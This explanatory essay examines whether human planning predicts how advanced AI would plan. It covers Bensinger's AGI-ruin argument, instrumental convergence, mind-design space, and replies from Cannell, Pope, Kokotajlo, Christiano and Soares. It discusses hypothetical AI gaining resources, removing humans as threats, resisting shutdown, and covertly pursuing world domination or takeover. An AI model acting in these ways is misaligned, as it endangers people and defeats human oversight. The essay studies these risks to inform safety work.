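# Are Human Plans a Guide to the Plans of Advanced AI?

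## What it means to judge AI plans by human ones

People tend to predict how a very capable AI system would approach a hard task from how humans approach hard tasks. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how powerful AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, argued in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that it is misleading, because human planners closely resemble one another and AI systems need not resemble them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with something like the breadth of human ability.) Others reply that systems trained on human writing learn human ways of planning, or that an AI's plans could be quite unlike ours and still do no harm. The answer matters to anyone deciding how closely to check an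 AI system's work before acting on it.

Bensinger's example of a hard task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. A fast emulation would run quicker than the biological brain, so an emulated scientist might do years of thinking in weeks. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation of a human brain a few decades off.

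People have already drawn up plans for emulating brains. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap after a two-day workshop in Oxford, where neuroscientists, computing specialists and brain-scanning experts discussed the problems and milestones. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) gave a newer account in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They propose recording the activity of living brains, mapping the wiring of the same brains after death, and fitting a computer model to both. They would begin with a worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and move on to mammals once the method has been shown to work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research funder, that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. The images would cost $200–300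 million, and paying people to correct the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion.

A reader who hears that an AI system has a plan for whole-brain emulation will probably picture this human plan with the slow parts sped up. The AI would use the same microscopes and the same flies, proofreading would be cheaper, and someone would apply for funding. The reader would also assume, without being told, that the AI would buy the microscopes rather than seize them, that it would stop if the funders pulled out, and that the human brains, which the mapping destroys, would come from consenting donors who had already died. Readers make these assumptions without noticing because nearly every plan they have come across was made by a person who took these conditions for granted.

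### Plans and what produces them

A plan here is a sequence of actions meant to bring about some state of the world. This report follows Bensinger in counting thoughts and written outputs as actions, so a system that only answers questions still has plans. For example, a laboratory protocol that it writes for somebody else to follow is part of a plan. A plan generator is any process that proposes and selects plans, such as a human brain, a trained network or a search algorithm. A generator's distribution over plans is how likely it is to produce each possible plan.

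An invented example shows why the distribution matters. The goal is for a piano in a third-floor flat to end up on the pavement outside. One planner, the foreman of a removal firm, might use the stairs in seventy out of a hundred such jobs, hire a hoist in twenty-five and take the piano apart in five. The other planner is a program that works through possible action sequences from the shortest upwards and returns the first one that gets the piano to the pavement, which will nearly always be to push it out of the window.

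Both planners reach the stated goal, and both could have chosen any of these plans. The program chooses the window with probability near one. The foreman chooses it with probability near zero because he considers the piano, the window frame and anyone walking below, although nobody wrote those into the goal. Someone who had only ever watched foremen would call the job safe. A "dangerous plan" is one that would cause catastrophic harm to people if someone carried it out, whether or not harm is its aim. The definition leaves out motive because the program can endanger passers-by without aiming to harm them.

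Trained systems complicate the comparison because training selects a generator of plans rather than the plans themselves. A commenter on Bensinger's post distinguished favouring short plans, as the piano program does, from favouring simple models of the world and of action, which then produce plans. The commenter thought the second kind of simplicity bears more on whether an AI's thinking resembles a person's. A simple model of the world might still include the passers-by whom a short plan could harm.

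### What makes an analogy good

Judging AI plans by human ones is arguing from analogy, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when such arguments succeed. Paul Bartha describes their form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A source (here, the human planner) resembles a target (the AI system) in known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book on analogy, adds that people typically use analogy in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. The study of advanced AI fits that description fairly well.

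Counting the similarities between human and AI plans does not settle whether one is a guide to the other, because similarities are easy to find. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does, and he thought it not unreasonable that they might have inhabitants too. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

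In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse drew a distinction that explains what has gone wrong. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between source and target, while vertical relations connect features within each of them, such as a planet's distance from its sun and its capacity for life. Hesse required an observable likeness between the two domains, a causal link within the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, finds these conditions too strict. Mathematicians use analogies that involve no causes, and Benjamin Franklin rightly predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning because he had listed other properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no mechanism connecting them. Bartha keeps the core of Hesse's idea by requiring the arguer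 to state a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

An AI system might write good English, know neuroscience and set out its steps in order, as a human scientist does. To decide whether its plans will be as harmless as the scientist's, Bartha's test requires us to ask what makes the scientist's plans harmless. The likely reasons are that scientists mostly care what happens to other people, that they would lose their jobs or go to prison if they did serious harm, and that one scientist working alone cannot do very much. Their good English has little to do with it. Bensinger suggests similar reasons in a footnote, where he says people feel safe about plans because the plans are weak or because the brains behind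 them share a common human psychology. We should look for each of these in the AI system itself, because its surface resemblance to a scientist is a poor guide to whether any of them is present.

What the system is made of does not settle the question either. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike, so having chips instead of neurons is not by itself an objection. A closer likeness can also weaken an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which some take as a hint of life on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for the earlier Mars. Similarly, a system that can deceive as well as people can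 is more like a person than one that cannot deceive at all, but this likeness is not reassuring.

### Harmlessness, method and prediction

People draw at least three conclusions from human plans to AI plans, and the connection that would support each is different.

Judging AI plans by human ones can mean expecting them to be about as harmless. This is a modest standard, since people have planned wars. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if people can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. He adds that such systems would need good prosocial motives, and that what code would produce them is an unsolved problem.

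Another conclusion is that AI systems will use methods similar to human ones. The nature of the task partly supports this. Anyone who wants a wiring diagram of a brain has to observe the wiring, and physics allows only so many ways of doing that. But other parts of a human method come from human limits, such as a small working memory, a need for sleep and a forty-year career. Those parts give no reason to expect the same of a planner without these limits.

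The third conclusion is that people can predict AI plans by imagining what they would do themselves. This method works between people to the extent that their minds are similar. The conclusion can hold or fail independently of the other two. A burglar's methods are human and often easy to predict, but they are harmful. A chess program harms no one, but a spectator who is sure it will win may be unable to guess its next move.

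The same evidence can bear on method, harmlessness and prediction to different degrees. An experiment that gives AI systems and people the same task and compares what they do is direct evidence about method. It is evidence about harmlessness only if the task allowed a harmful plan that would have worked, and about prediction only if somebody wrote down a forecast beforehand. A record of good behaviour by today's systems is evidence that plans of the strength they can manage are harmless, but extending that conclusion to plans on the scale of whole-brain emulation requires a further inference.

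### Three grounds for prediction

What an AI system will do can also be predicted on grounds other than its likeness to people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave three grounds for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human: its design, its inheritance from a human template, and the reasons for action it would have under nearly any goal. Each position in the dispute over human and AI plans rests mainly on one of these.

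Bensinger's rests on the last, which Bostrom calls convergent instrumental reasons. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives $100 billion as the budget threshold for a wiring map of a whole human brain, and a planner who wants that map has a reason to get that much money whether the purpose is to cure dementia or to win a bet. Bostrom limits the claim. An agent that has no easy way to gather resources, or has rivals of similar power, may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. We can also foresee only that the agent would pursue such steps, not the particular actions it would take. An observer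 relying on this ground might therefore expect a plan to be dangerous without knowing how it would unfold.

People who expect AI to plan much as humans do base that expectation on inheritance from humans. Bostrom applied this idea narrowly, to a digital mind made directly from a human template, such as a high-fidelity brain emulation. Such a mind might keep the motives of the original, though he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Oddly, if the plan in Bensinger's example succeeded, it would produce this kind of AI, for which reasoning from human beings is most clearly justified. Whether inheritance also applies to current systems depends on how developers make them.

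Developers train these models in two broad stages. In pretraining, they take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust the numbers until the network predicts well how a passage of text, usually written by a person, continues. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a grant application as its writer might have. Many settings of the numbers would fit the text about equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some of these solutions rather than others. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Many models now write at length before they answer, and this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is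 part of the plan under the definition above. Pretraining trains the network to match human writing, but in RL a human way of reaching a high score gets no extra credit unless the scorer gives it.

A model trained on a person's writing inherits less from that person than a copy of their brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary, which they call a simulation because it reproduces the writer's style and opinions without the inner causes that produced them. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation, which copies the brain itself, would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A modern pretraining corpus is vastly larger and comes from a great many writers, which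 helps a model learn what people have in common more than it helps it reproduce any one mind. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks that pretraining plausibly gives a model human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, and that this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. He grants that a system can understand a concept without being moved by it.

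Carlsmith's own position is based mainly on design. In Bostrom's version of this argument, if the designers can make a system stably pursue the goal they set, observers can predict that it will pursue that goal. Carlsmith wants AI systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to go rogue, such as by resisting shutdown or seizing power, which is less ambitious than giving them ideal goals. He thinks systems with quite alien motives could meet this standard, but it is hard to know in advance that they would. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay in the same series, distinguishes the problem of getting a system to follow instructions where disobedience could do little damage from the further problem of ensuring that it still does so where disobedience would be dangerous. Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make this harder, because people are worse at predicting how such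 motives will apply in a new case.

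## The case that AI plans come from a different distribution

Bensinger's argument about plans is part of a longer list of ten reasons for expecting disaster from AGI. He wrote it after the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz asked for a short version of the case that a layman could follow. The part of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that deals with plans comes down to five premises:

1. The danger lies in sequences of actions that push the world into some state that is very hard to reach, whatever produced those sequences.
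2. Humans wrote most of the impressive plans we encounter today, so it is tempting to view any strong plan through a human lens.
3. Humans overlap hugely in values, thinking styles and capabilities, and AI systems need not share any of these.
4. Current machine learning is on track to produce things that are, in the ways that matter, more like a randomly sampled plan than like the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns". (John von Neumann was a famously brilliant twentieth-century mathematician.)
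5. The difference between the two lies in a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain, and raising an AI like a human child would not put that machinery there.

The random plan comes from a thought experiment in which one plan is drawn at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed in producing fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would, with very high probability, kill everyone. A plan that succeeds at something so hard probably involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat. Other researchers, including Alex Turner, dispute this claim about successful plans.

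Let R be the random draw, H the distribution of human planners and A the distribution of some AI system. R(danger | success) is the probability that a plan drawn from R is dangerous, given that it would succeed. Bensinger holds that this is close to 1. H(danger | success) has been low for the goals people have achieved so far. The quantity we care about is A(danger | success), which Bensinger expects to be high because he thinks A is closer to R than to H "in the ways that matter". That qualifier is essential because an AI's plans could look random in nearly every respect and still match human plans in leaving people alive, in which case the resemblance to R would be harmless.

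In his footnote on why people feel safe about plans, Bensinger concedes that neither picture is a particularly good approximation of machine learning systems. He argues that the usual grounds for optimism, weak plans and human authors, will not carry over, because machine learning systems lack what he calls human psychological universals and will not stay weak indefinitely. *Mind design space*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of what the universals include. You can assume that a complete stranger feels happiness, sadness and anger, can see and hear, and speaks a language.

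Given this concession, someone has to show which picture an AI system is closer to if it resembles neither closely, and Bensinger offers no measurement. But his explanation of our optimism does not depend on one. A person who trusts an AI's plan because plans have usually been fine is relying on the track record of weak planners and human planners.

A commenter on the post suggested that human plans have also been safe because people check them. The builders of the atomic bomb, for example, worked out beforehand whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The commenter expected that a mixed group of humans and slightly superhuman AIs, with the usual scientific reviews, would not be much more dangerous than science already is. This seems right for plans that the reviewers can follow, but it is less reassuring for a plan that succeeds because it uses ideas no reviewer has had.

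### Plans or agents

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to how Bensinger framed the first premise. Bensinger had introduced the premise by saying it was a common misconception that AGI is dangerous because of something murky about "agents" or self-awareness. Ngo replied on Twitter that he was worried about exactly that, agents trying to achieve goals, and that Bensinger was calling the core of the problem a misconception. He added that he had once tried to teach an introductory class his own nuanced view of agency as "the basics", and it had gone badly.

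In response to the complaint about teaching, Bensinger said he wrote the post to summarise his own reasons, not to make the most persuasive or digestible case for others. He addressed the substance most clearly in the comments on his post, in reply to a different critic. That critic thought that most short plans for a very hard goal would amount to running an extremely capable AI on a computer cluster and following its output, so the danger would again come from an agent. Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to how the plan kills people.

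He also gave a practical reason for talking about action sequences. If people think of the AI as a lion, they will think a cage solves the problem, and may let the AI recommend plans so long as it cannot carry them out. But a dangerous plan is still dangerous when humans carry it out. Someone who follows a laboratory protocol they do not understand gets the protocol's result, whatever they intended.

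Ngo's objection still has some force, because nobody will actually choose plans at random. A dangerous plan would most likely come from a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. A fixed list of instructions for building a brain emulation would also fail when something unexpected happened, such as a microscope breaking, unless it said how to adapt. A plan that pursues a goal and adapts to surprises is already much like an agent. For goals this hard, the two descriptions may identify mostly the same dangers. But they suggest different precautions, because Bensinger's draws attention to what people do with the output and Ngo's to what the system is trying to achieve.

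### The space of possible minds

The idea behind the third premise is older than language models. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces it to "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The best-known version in AI safety is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Bensinger works. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because AIs are not a natural class as humans are. Humans share a brain architecture because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much. Two AI designs need not have anything comparable in common, and he wrote that they might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

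Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a map. Humans fit into one tiny dot, which lies inside a larger region of minds that are smarter than us but still people in some sense. Around that is a region of whatever such minds might grow into, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds. He then considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion of these, and each is a possible counterexample to a claim that all minds do something and a possible example for a claim that at least one mind does it.

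He thinks people make confident claims about all minds mainly because they imagine what they would do in the mind's place. His illustration, also from 2008, is the pulp science fiction cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. The reader in the brain-emulation example, who assumed that an AI would buy its microscopes, makes a similar mistake. The reader rules out stealing them because of their own upbringing and fear of prison, which are not properties of the plan.

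One of Yudkowsky's arguments is weak. He pointed out that animals, plants and bacteria all use essentially the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, and took this as a sign of how much we have in common with a petunia. A commenter replied that things can share parts without being alike overall. The commenter's example was the word "the", which occurs in every English poem, novel and legal document but does not make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a novel in another language. The commenter still agreed with Yudkowsky's larger point that the space of possible minds is very big.

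A more serious difficulty is that we can't tell from the size of the space which minds people will build. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reopened discussion of the essay, a commenter asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that human civilisation could practically invent in the near term. Almost all possible arrangements of steel and glass are rubble, but knowing this barely helps us predict what an architect will produce. To predict what AI will be like, we also need some account of how developers' methods lead to particular minds within the space.

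Yudkowsky's warning also applies to pessimists. If we should not say that all minds do something, we should not say that every advanced AI would try to seize resources. Bensinger allows for this, since he says only that the vast majority of successful plans for very hard goals are dangerous. Yudkowsky also recommends asking what a mind would do given its particular makeup. His essay gives us much stronger reason not to assume that an AI is like us than to think that any given AI is unlike us. To argue that an AI is unlike us, Bensinger needs his premises about machine learning and the brain.

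### The machinery behind a good upbringing

One proposal for getting human-like plans from an AI is to train it as we raise a child. Bensinger responds with an older argument of Yudkowsky's, the detached lever fallacy. The name comes from a television story about space travellers whose enemies have ships that can pass through asteroids. The travellers capture one of these ships and take the lever that controls this ability back to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, a lever does nothing without the machinery behind it. People make this mistake because the lever is the part they can see and move.

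Kind but firm parents are a lever in this sense. They tend to produce a decent adult because a child inherits a lot of machinery that responds to kindness and firmness in particular ways. Yudkowsky observes that such conditional responses take more genetic complexity than unconditional ones. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather needs everything that an always-furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and a link from that sense to the fur. An observer can easily credit the cold for the coat and overlook this inherited machinery.

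Children who grow up among adults speaking a makeshift mixture of languages without a proper grammar end up speaking a new language that has one. They did not copy the grammar from the adults, so they must have contributed something themselves. An AI that lacked whatever they contributed would turn out differently, even with the same upbringing. In Yudkowsky's example, a system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips will still have that goal after a childhood with loving parents.

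Part of this argument is out of date. In 2008 Yudkowsky was thinking of AI whose programmers wrote its code themselves, and he asked whether they would really write, line by line, the reactions of a sullen teenager. A language model instead learns patterns from text, which includes many examples of how sullen teenagers react. So it can show human-like reactions that no one programmed, at least in what it writes.

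Yudkowsky has since made the same point about trained systems. In the written discussion *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked him whether evolution has prepared humans to take reward and punishment as moral lessons, whereas a mind without that preparation would learn only to comply on the surface. Yudkowsky agreed and said several other things would go wrong as well. He thought that even if one or three of them went just as they do in children, it would not be enough. He argued that developers cannot expect training to work the way raising a child does, because raising a child sets off complicated mechanisms particular to children.

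Bensinger leaves open the possibility that the problem can be solved. Developers could reproduce the human machinery in an AI in a lot of detail, or build other machinery that is safe for different reasons. Either way, the system would have to choose from a much narrower range of plans that are far less dangerous than the rest but still powerful enough to be useful. It would also have to keep doing so in situations unlike its training, which is hard because new scientific work consists largely of situations nobody has been in before.

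### Modelling people without being like them

Bensinger argued in 2023 that learning from humans would not make systems like GPT human, even if they could scale up to inventing whole-brain emulation, which he doubted. Language models seem to be an exception to all this because in pretraining they learn to predict what people write, but a system does not need to be human to model humans well, just as it does not need to be a cloud to model clouds. He thinks this is harder to see with humans only because humans and AI systems are both intelligent, which makes it easy to slide from "the AI models humans" to "the AI is basically a human".

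Many settings of a network fit the same text about equally well, so the network could make its predictions through many different internal processes. One of these would work something like a person, with a person's motives. Bensinger expects that most of the others would each be "a relatively complex and alien optimization process" that happens to be good at imitation, and perhaps at many other things. If training produces one of those, the system's human-sounding text comes from its skill at imitation, and we can infer little from it about what the system would do with a goal of its own.

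MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that Yudkowsky published in 2022, argues that an AI does not think in the concepts people use, and that what goes on inside a language model is probably very alien, quite apart from our inability to read it. It also argues that words record only the surface of human thought, so the training data does not contain the underlying processes for a system to copy. Yudkowsky infers that imitating human words probably cannot by itself produce a very powerful system, unless the system becomes intelligent enough to work out how humans function. He says such a system would no longer really be working as imitated human thought. He does not claim that any difficulty on the list is impossible to overcome, and he thinks people could succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

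The cloud comparison is less convincing for plans than for weather. A computer model of a cloud produces numbers, not rain, but a model that predicts the plan a neuroscientist would write produces an actual plan, which someone could carry out. If the prediction is accurate, the plan is as safe as the neuroscientist's own, however strange the process that generated it. So for tasks that people already know how to do, accurate imitation would give human-like plans even if Bensinger is right about what is inside the model. For fast whole-brain emulation, there is no successful human plan to predict, so the system has to come up with something that is not in the data. How it chooses between plans then matters a great deal, and this is the case Bensinger has in mind.

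In the comments, Jacob Cannell, who writes on the similarities between brains and neural networks, argued that the two learn similar internal functions because they learn from similar data with similar objectives. Another commenter objected that this proved too much, and gave the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. With unlimited computing power, it would predict human text extremely well, possibly by simulating whole worlds with people in them. But it works nothing like a person, and any humans it simulated would not necessarily choose its plans. No one can build such a predictor, so the example does not establish what real networks do, but it does show that a system could in principle predict humans well without choosing plans as they do.

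### Alien drives and indifference

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a fuller account of what might be inside AI systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts a network's numbers, but they do not design what those numbers end up doing and mostly cannot interpret it. Soares and Yudkowsky expect these systems to have drives connected to their training in tangled and unpredictable ways. They compare this to human evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. It left us with a liking for sweetness, and we now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution had selected for would not have predicted artificial sweeteners.

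This version adds to the argument about random plans by explaining how an AI could learn from human data, behave well during training and still end up wanting things that no human wants. The analogy is open to question because developers, unlike evolution, have targets in mind and can test and retrain a model. How much this helps depends on whether their tests would reveal a strange drive before it mattered. In a reply to the book, Joe Carlsmith says that an AI with alien drives might still be safe.

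Alien drives need not include any wish to hurt people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to us would kill us anyway. It could use the energy in living things, and if it took the sun's energy instead, the Earth would freeze. A civilisation that has built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival. He notes that horses became much rarer once people had cars, and that many of the remaining horses survive because some people like them.

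In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned how much this shows. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI roughly a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain. Human societies spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including the environment and gods that most of them doubt exist. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and he thought conflict between powerful AIs was a more likely cause than pure indifference.

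Soares replied that he had set out only to show what follows if the AI does not care at all, and that whether it will care is a separate premise. He expected that getting an AI to care even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but said that such an AI might prefer to build an improved imitation of us, much as people who want to preserve nature might also want to redesign it to remove animal suffering. The disagreement matters for Bensinger's conclusion because, if Christiano is right, A could differ from H in almost every way and a small overlap in values would still save many lives.

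### A more modest version

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, complained that any training process can be described as random sampling from some distribution, so the phrase is uninformative until someone specifies the distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in the same comment thread that Bensinger rephrase the argument. In Kokotajlo's version, human plans have unusual properties that come from human biology, human culture, and the interaction between them. Big neural networks will lack these features, so their plans will come from a significantly different distribution. He expected the gap to be "much bigger than the difference between any two humans". He thought this was a reason to expect disaster because of instrumental convergence.

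Kokotajlo's version is easier to defend because it claims much less. It does not depend on how training searches through possible networks, or on any resemblance between a network and a random plan. Its main evidence is a list of things that humans have and AI systems do not, such as a body, a childhood and ancestors who lived in groups. The most doubtful item on the list is culture, because a language model is trained on more of human culture than any person has read. Kokotajlo acknowledged that training on human data might give it somewhat human-like inductive biases.

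The danger follows less directly from the weaker claim that AI plans would be very different from ours. If nearly all randomly drawn plans that succeed are deadly, then a planner that draws almost at random is deadly too. But a planner that is merely very different from us might differ in a good way, for example by being far more cautious than any person and giving up whenever it was unsure of the side effects. Kokotajlo relies on instrumental convergence to argue that the difference is probably dangerous. Seizing resources helps with most hard goals, and human plans mostly avoid it for reasons specific to humans, so a planner without those reasons will probably not avoid it. A critic of this step would have to show that a system can have other reasons to avoid seizing resources that work as well as the human ones.

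Kokotajlo also tried to convey the size of the gap with a thought experiment. Suppose we met aliens clever enough to build an industrial civilisation, brought some of their children to Earth, and raised them in an orphanage where they had to watch television, read the internet and play video games. He thought language models would still be more alien than those children, while Cannell expected such children to turn out as "mostly earthlings in alien bodies". Like a language model, the children would have our culture without our biology, but their ancestors would have evolved among others of their kind. Kokotajlo's ranking makes sense if that evolutionary history accounts for much of what makes human plans safe.

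### Who has to prove what

If we cannot measure the gap, it matters who bears the burden of proof. A commenter called dxu argued that nobody should need to describe precisely how human and AI inductive biases differ. In dxu's view, it should be enough that they do, because an arbitrary bias unlike our own is unlikely to pick out the same kinds of plans. Pope replied that people's inductive biases also differ from one another, without making them all enemies. Kokotajlo called this a fair point but added that many people would say some humans are deeply opposed to others. He still placed the burden of proof firmly on anyone who says that things will probably be fine.

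Bensinger's post quotes a conversation between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander about how to treat uncertainty. Yudkowsky argued that doubt about how AI works is no reason to move towards even odds of a good outcome, just as someone who is unsure how rockets work should not expect their rocket to land on target. Englander answered that AI is not like a rocket under some of the competing theories, and that giving those theories some weight should make a very confident prediction of disaster less confident. Yudkowsky replied that there will always be a chorus of optimists, even in a doomed world, so their presence is weak evidence against doom.

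Englander seems to be right about forecasts. Someone who says that disaster is nearly certain needs evidence, and so does someone who says it is very unlikely. But Kokotajlo's view of the burden of proof is much more persuasive as a rule for deciding whether to act on an AI's plan. Someone who wants to carry out the plan is asking everyone else to accept the risk, and we normally expect the maker of a new drug to show that it is safe before selling it, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful. Kokotajlo did see one "ray of hope", the massive amount of human-generated data in training, but he wanted a careful argument for it, because without one it looked to him like wishful thinking.

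## The case that AI inherits human ways of planning

Kokotajlo wanted a careful argument for why training on human data should make AI plans less alien. Jacob Cannell and Quintin Pope have come closest to giving one. However, Cannell denies that AI is therefore safe by default, and Pope thinks the implications for safety are unclear.

In its strongest form, the argument is roughly that language models learn human ways of planning from the text they are trained to predict. Much of that text records people planning things, in lab protocols, business proposals and letters to landlords, and the most efficient way to predict so much of it is to learn the habits of thought that produced it. Brains also learn largely by prediction, so a network and a brain would tend to reach similar solutions anyway. When the model later plans an experiment, it draws on what it has learned, so its plan rests on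 many of the same assumptions as a human scientist's. In terms of the distributions introduced earlier, A starts out close to H, and anyone who expects it to end up near the random draw R has to explain what would move it there.

### Distilling human minds

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) thinks a language model is a partial copy of human minds. He compares its training to distillation, a technique engineers use to copy neural networks they can't look inside. They need many examples of the networks' inputs and outputs, and a rough idea of how the networks are built. They then train a new network to give the same outputs for the same inputs, which works surprisingly well. Cannell thinks training on the internet is also distillation, with human brains as the original networks and their writing as the output.

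If this is right, the vast space of possible minds that Yudkowsky described doesn't matter, because an engineer who distils a network is not picking a new one from all the networks that could exist. Cannell calls the width of mind space "completely irrelevant".

Cannell says this way of thinking predicted, well in advance, that language models would share our quirks. In 2023 he observed that they wrote poems and code, struggled to multiply numbers, and were susceptible to flattery. The susceptibility to flattery is better evidence than the trouble with multiplication, which two very different systems might have for unrelated reasons. Answering questions doesn't require being susceptible to flattery, so the models probably picked it up from us. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a mix of abilities that would surprise us in a person. Pope noted that it might beat most people on many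 difficult exams and still could not reliably count the words in a sentence.

A commenter on Cannell's post objected that language only expresses thought, since people often struggle to put their thoughts into words. Yudkowsky similarly argues that words record only the surface of thinking. Someone replied that an image file is also only a compressed sample of a scene, yet we would not conclude that a network trained on images learns nothing about reality. The reply works for anything that leaves regular traces in text. Scientists often write down their reasons for choosing a microscope, but their protocols almost never mention that they are unwilling to steal one. People have written plenty elsewhere about theft and what they think of it, but a model would have to connect that writing to the protocol.

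Even if an AI learns everything from people, it can train on far more data than any person could, which makes it a kind of planner we have no experience with. Cannell estimates that a human lifetime amounts to about ten billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand lifetimes' worth. He thought GPT-4 knew far more than any one person but still lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In the comments on Bensinger's post, he compared the larger models to human brains trained for thousands of years.

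Cannell concedes that distillation "does not strongly entail that AGI will be aligned by default", though he thinks it defeats the argument that AGI will be unaligned by default. He writes that AI is dangerous because we are dangerous. He expects power-seeking AIs to work towards world domination covertly, keeping people alive because they would still be useful workers, and he thinks that if AI does cause our extinction, it will probably do so by slowly out-competing us economically. An ambitious human could have thought of these strategies. Cannell's argument gives us reason to expect human methods, and perhaps to expect that we could predict them, but we can infer much less from it about whether the plans would be harmless.

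### Few ways to build a mind

Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to a podcast in which Yudkowsky pictured the space of minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope finds this picture extremely misleading because real data with many dimensions almost always cluster along thin strands with great gaps between them, rather than filling the space evenly. In the space of possible photographs, for example, nearly every arrangement of coloured dots looks like static, and only a minute fraction look like anything at all. Pope thinks the powerful minds we could build in the near future occupy a similarly small region, so we can infer little from the size of the whole space about how far apart two of them are.

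A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky could accept all this. He had compared humans to cars of the same make painted in different colours, meaning that human minds differ along very few dimensions. If possible minds varied along 40 dimensions, humans might all have the same value on 37 of them. So a thin region can still have room for minds quite unlike ours, and Pope needs a further reason to think developers will end up in our part of it.

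Pope draws evidence from the history of AI research. Brains and language models both build a model of their surroundings mainly through prediction, then use a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. Engineers mostly arrived at this approach by looking for whatever worked on language, not by trying to copy the brain. They have also tried many alternatives, such as networks that edit their own weights and simulated evolution of network designs, but Pope says these mostly don't work very well. He infers that few learning processes can produce a powerful mind, and that evolution and engineers found similar ones.

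The supply of data is limited too. Developers train mostly on human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Pope thinks that data shape a trained mind more than the details of the learning process, because learning processes are simple and data are complicated. He even suggests that human minds vary more than near-future AI minds will, since people's lives differ a great deal while most AI systems would learn from much the same human sources.

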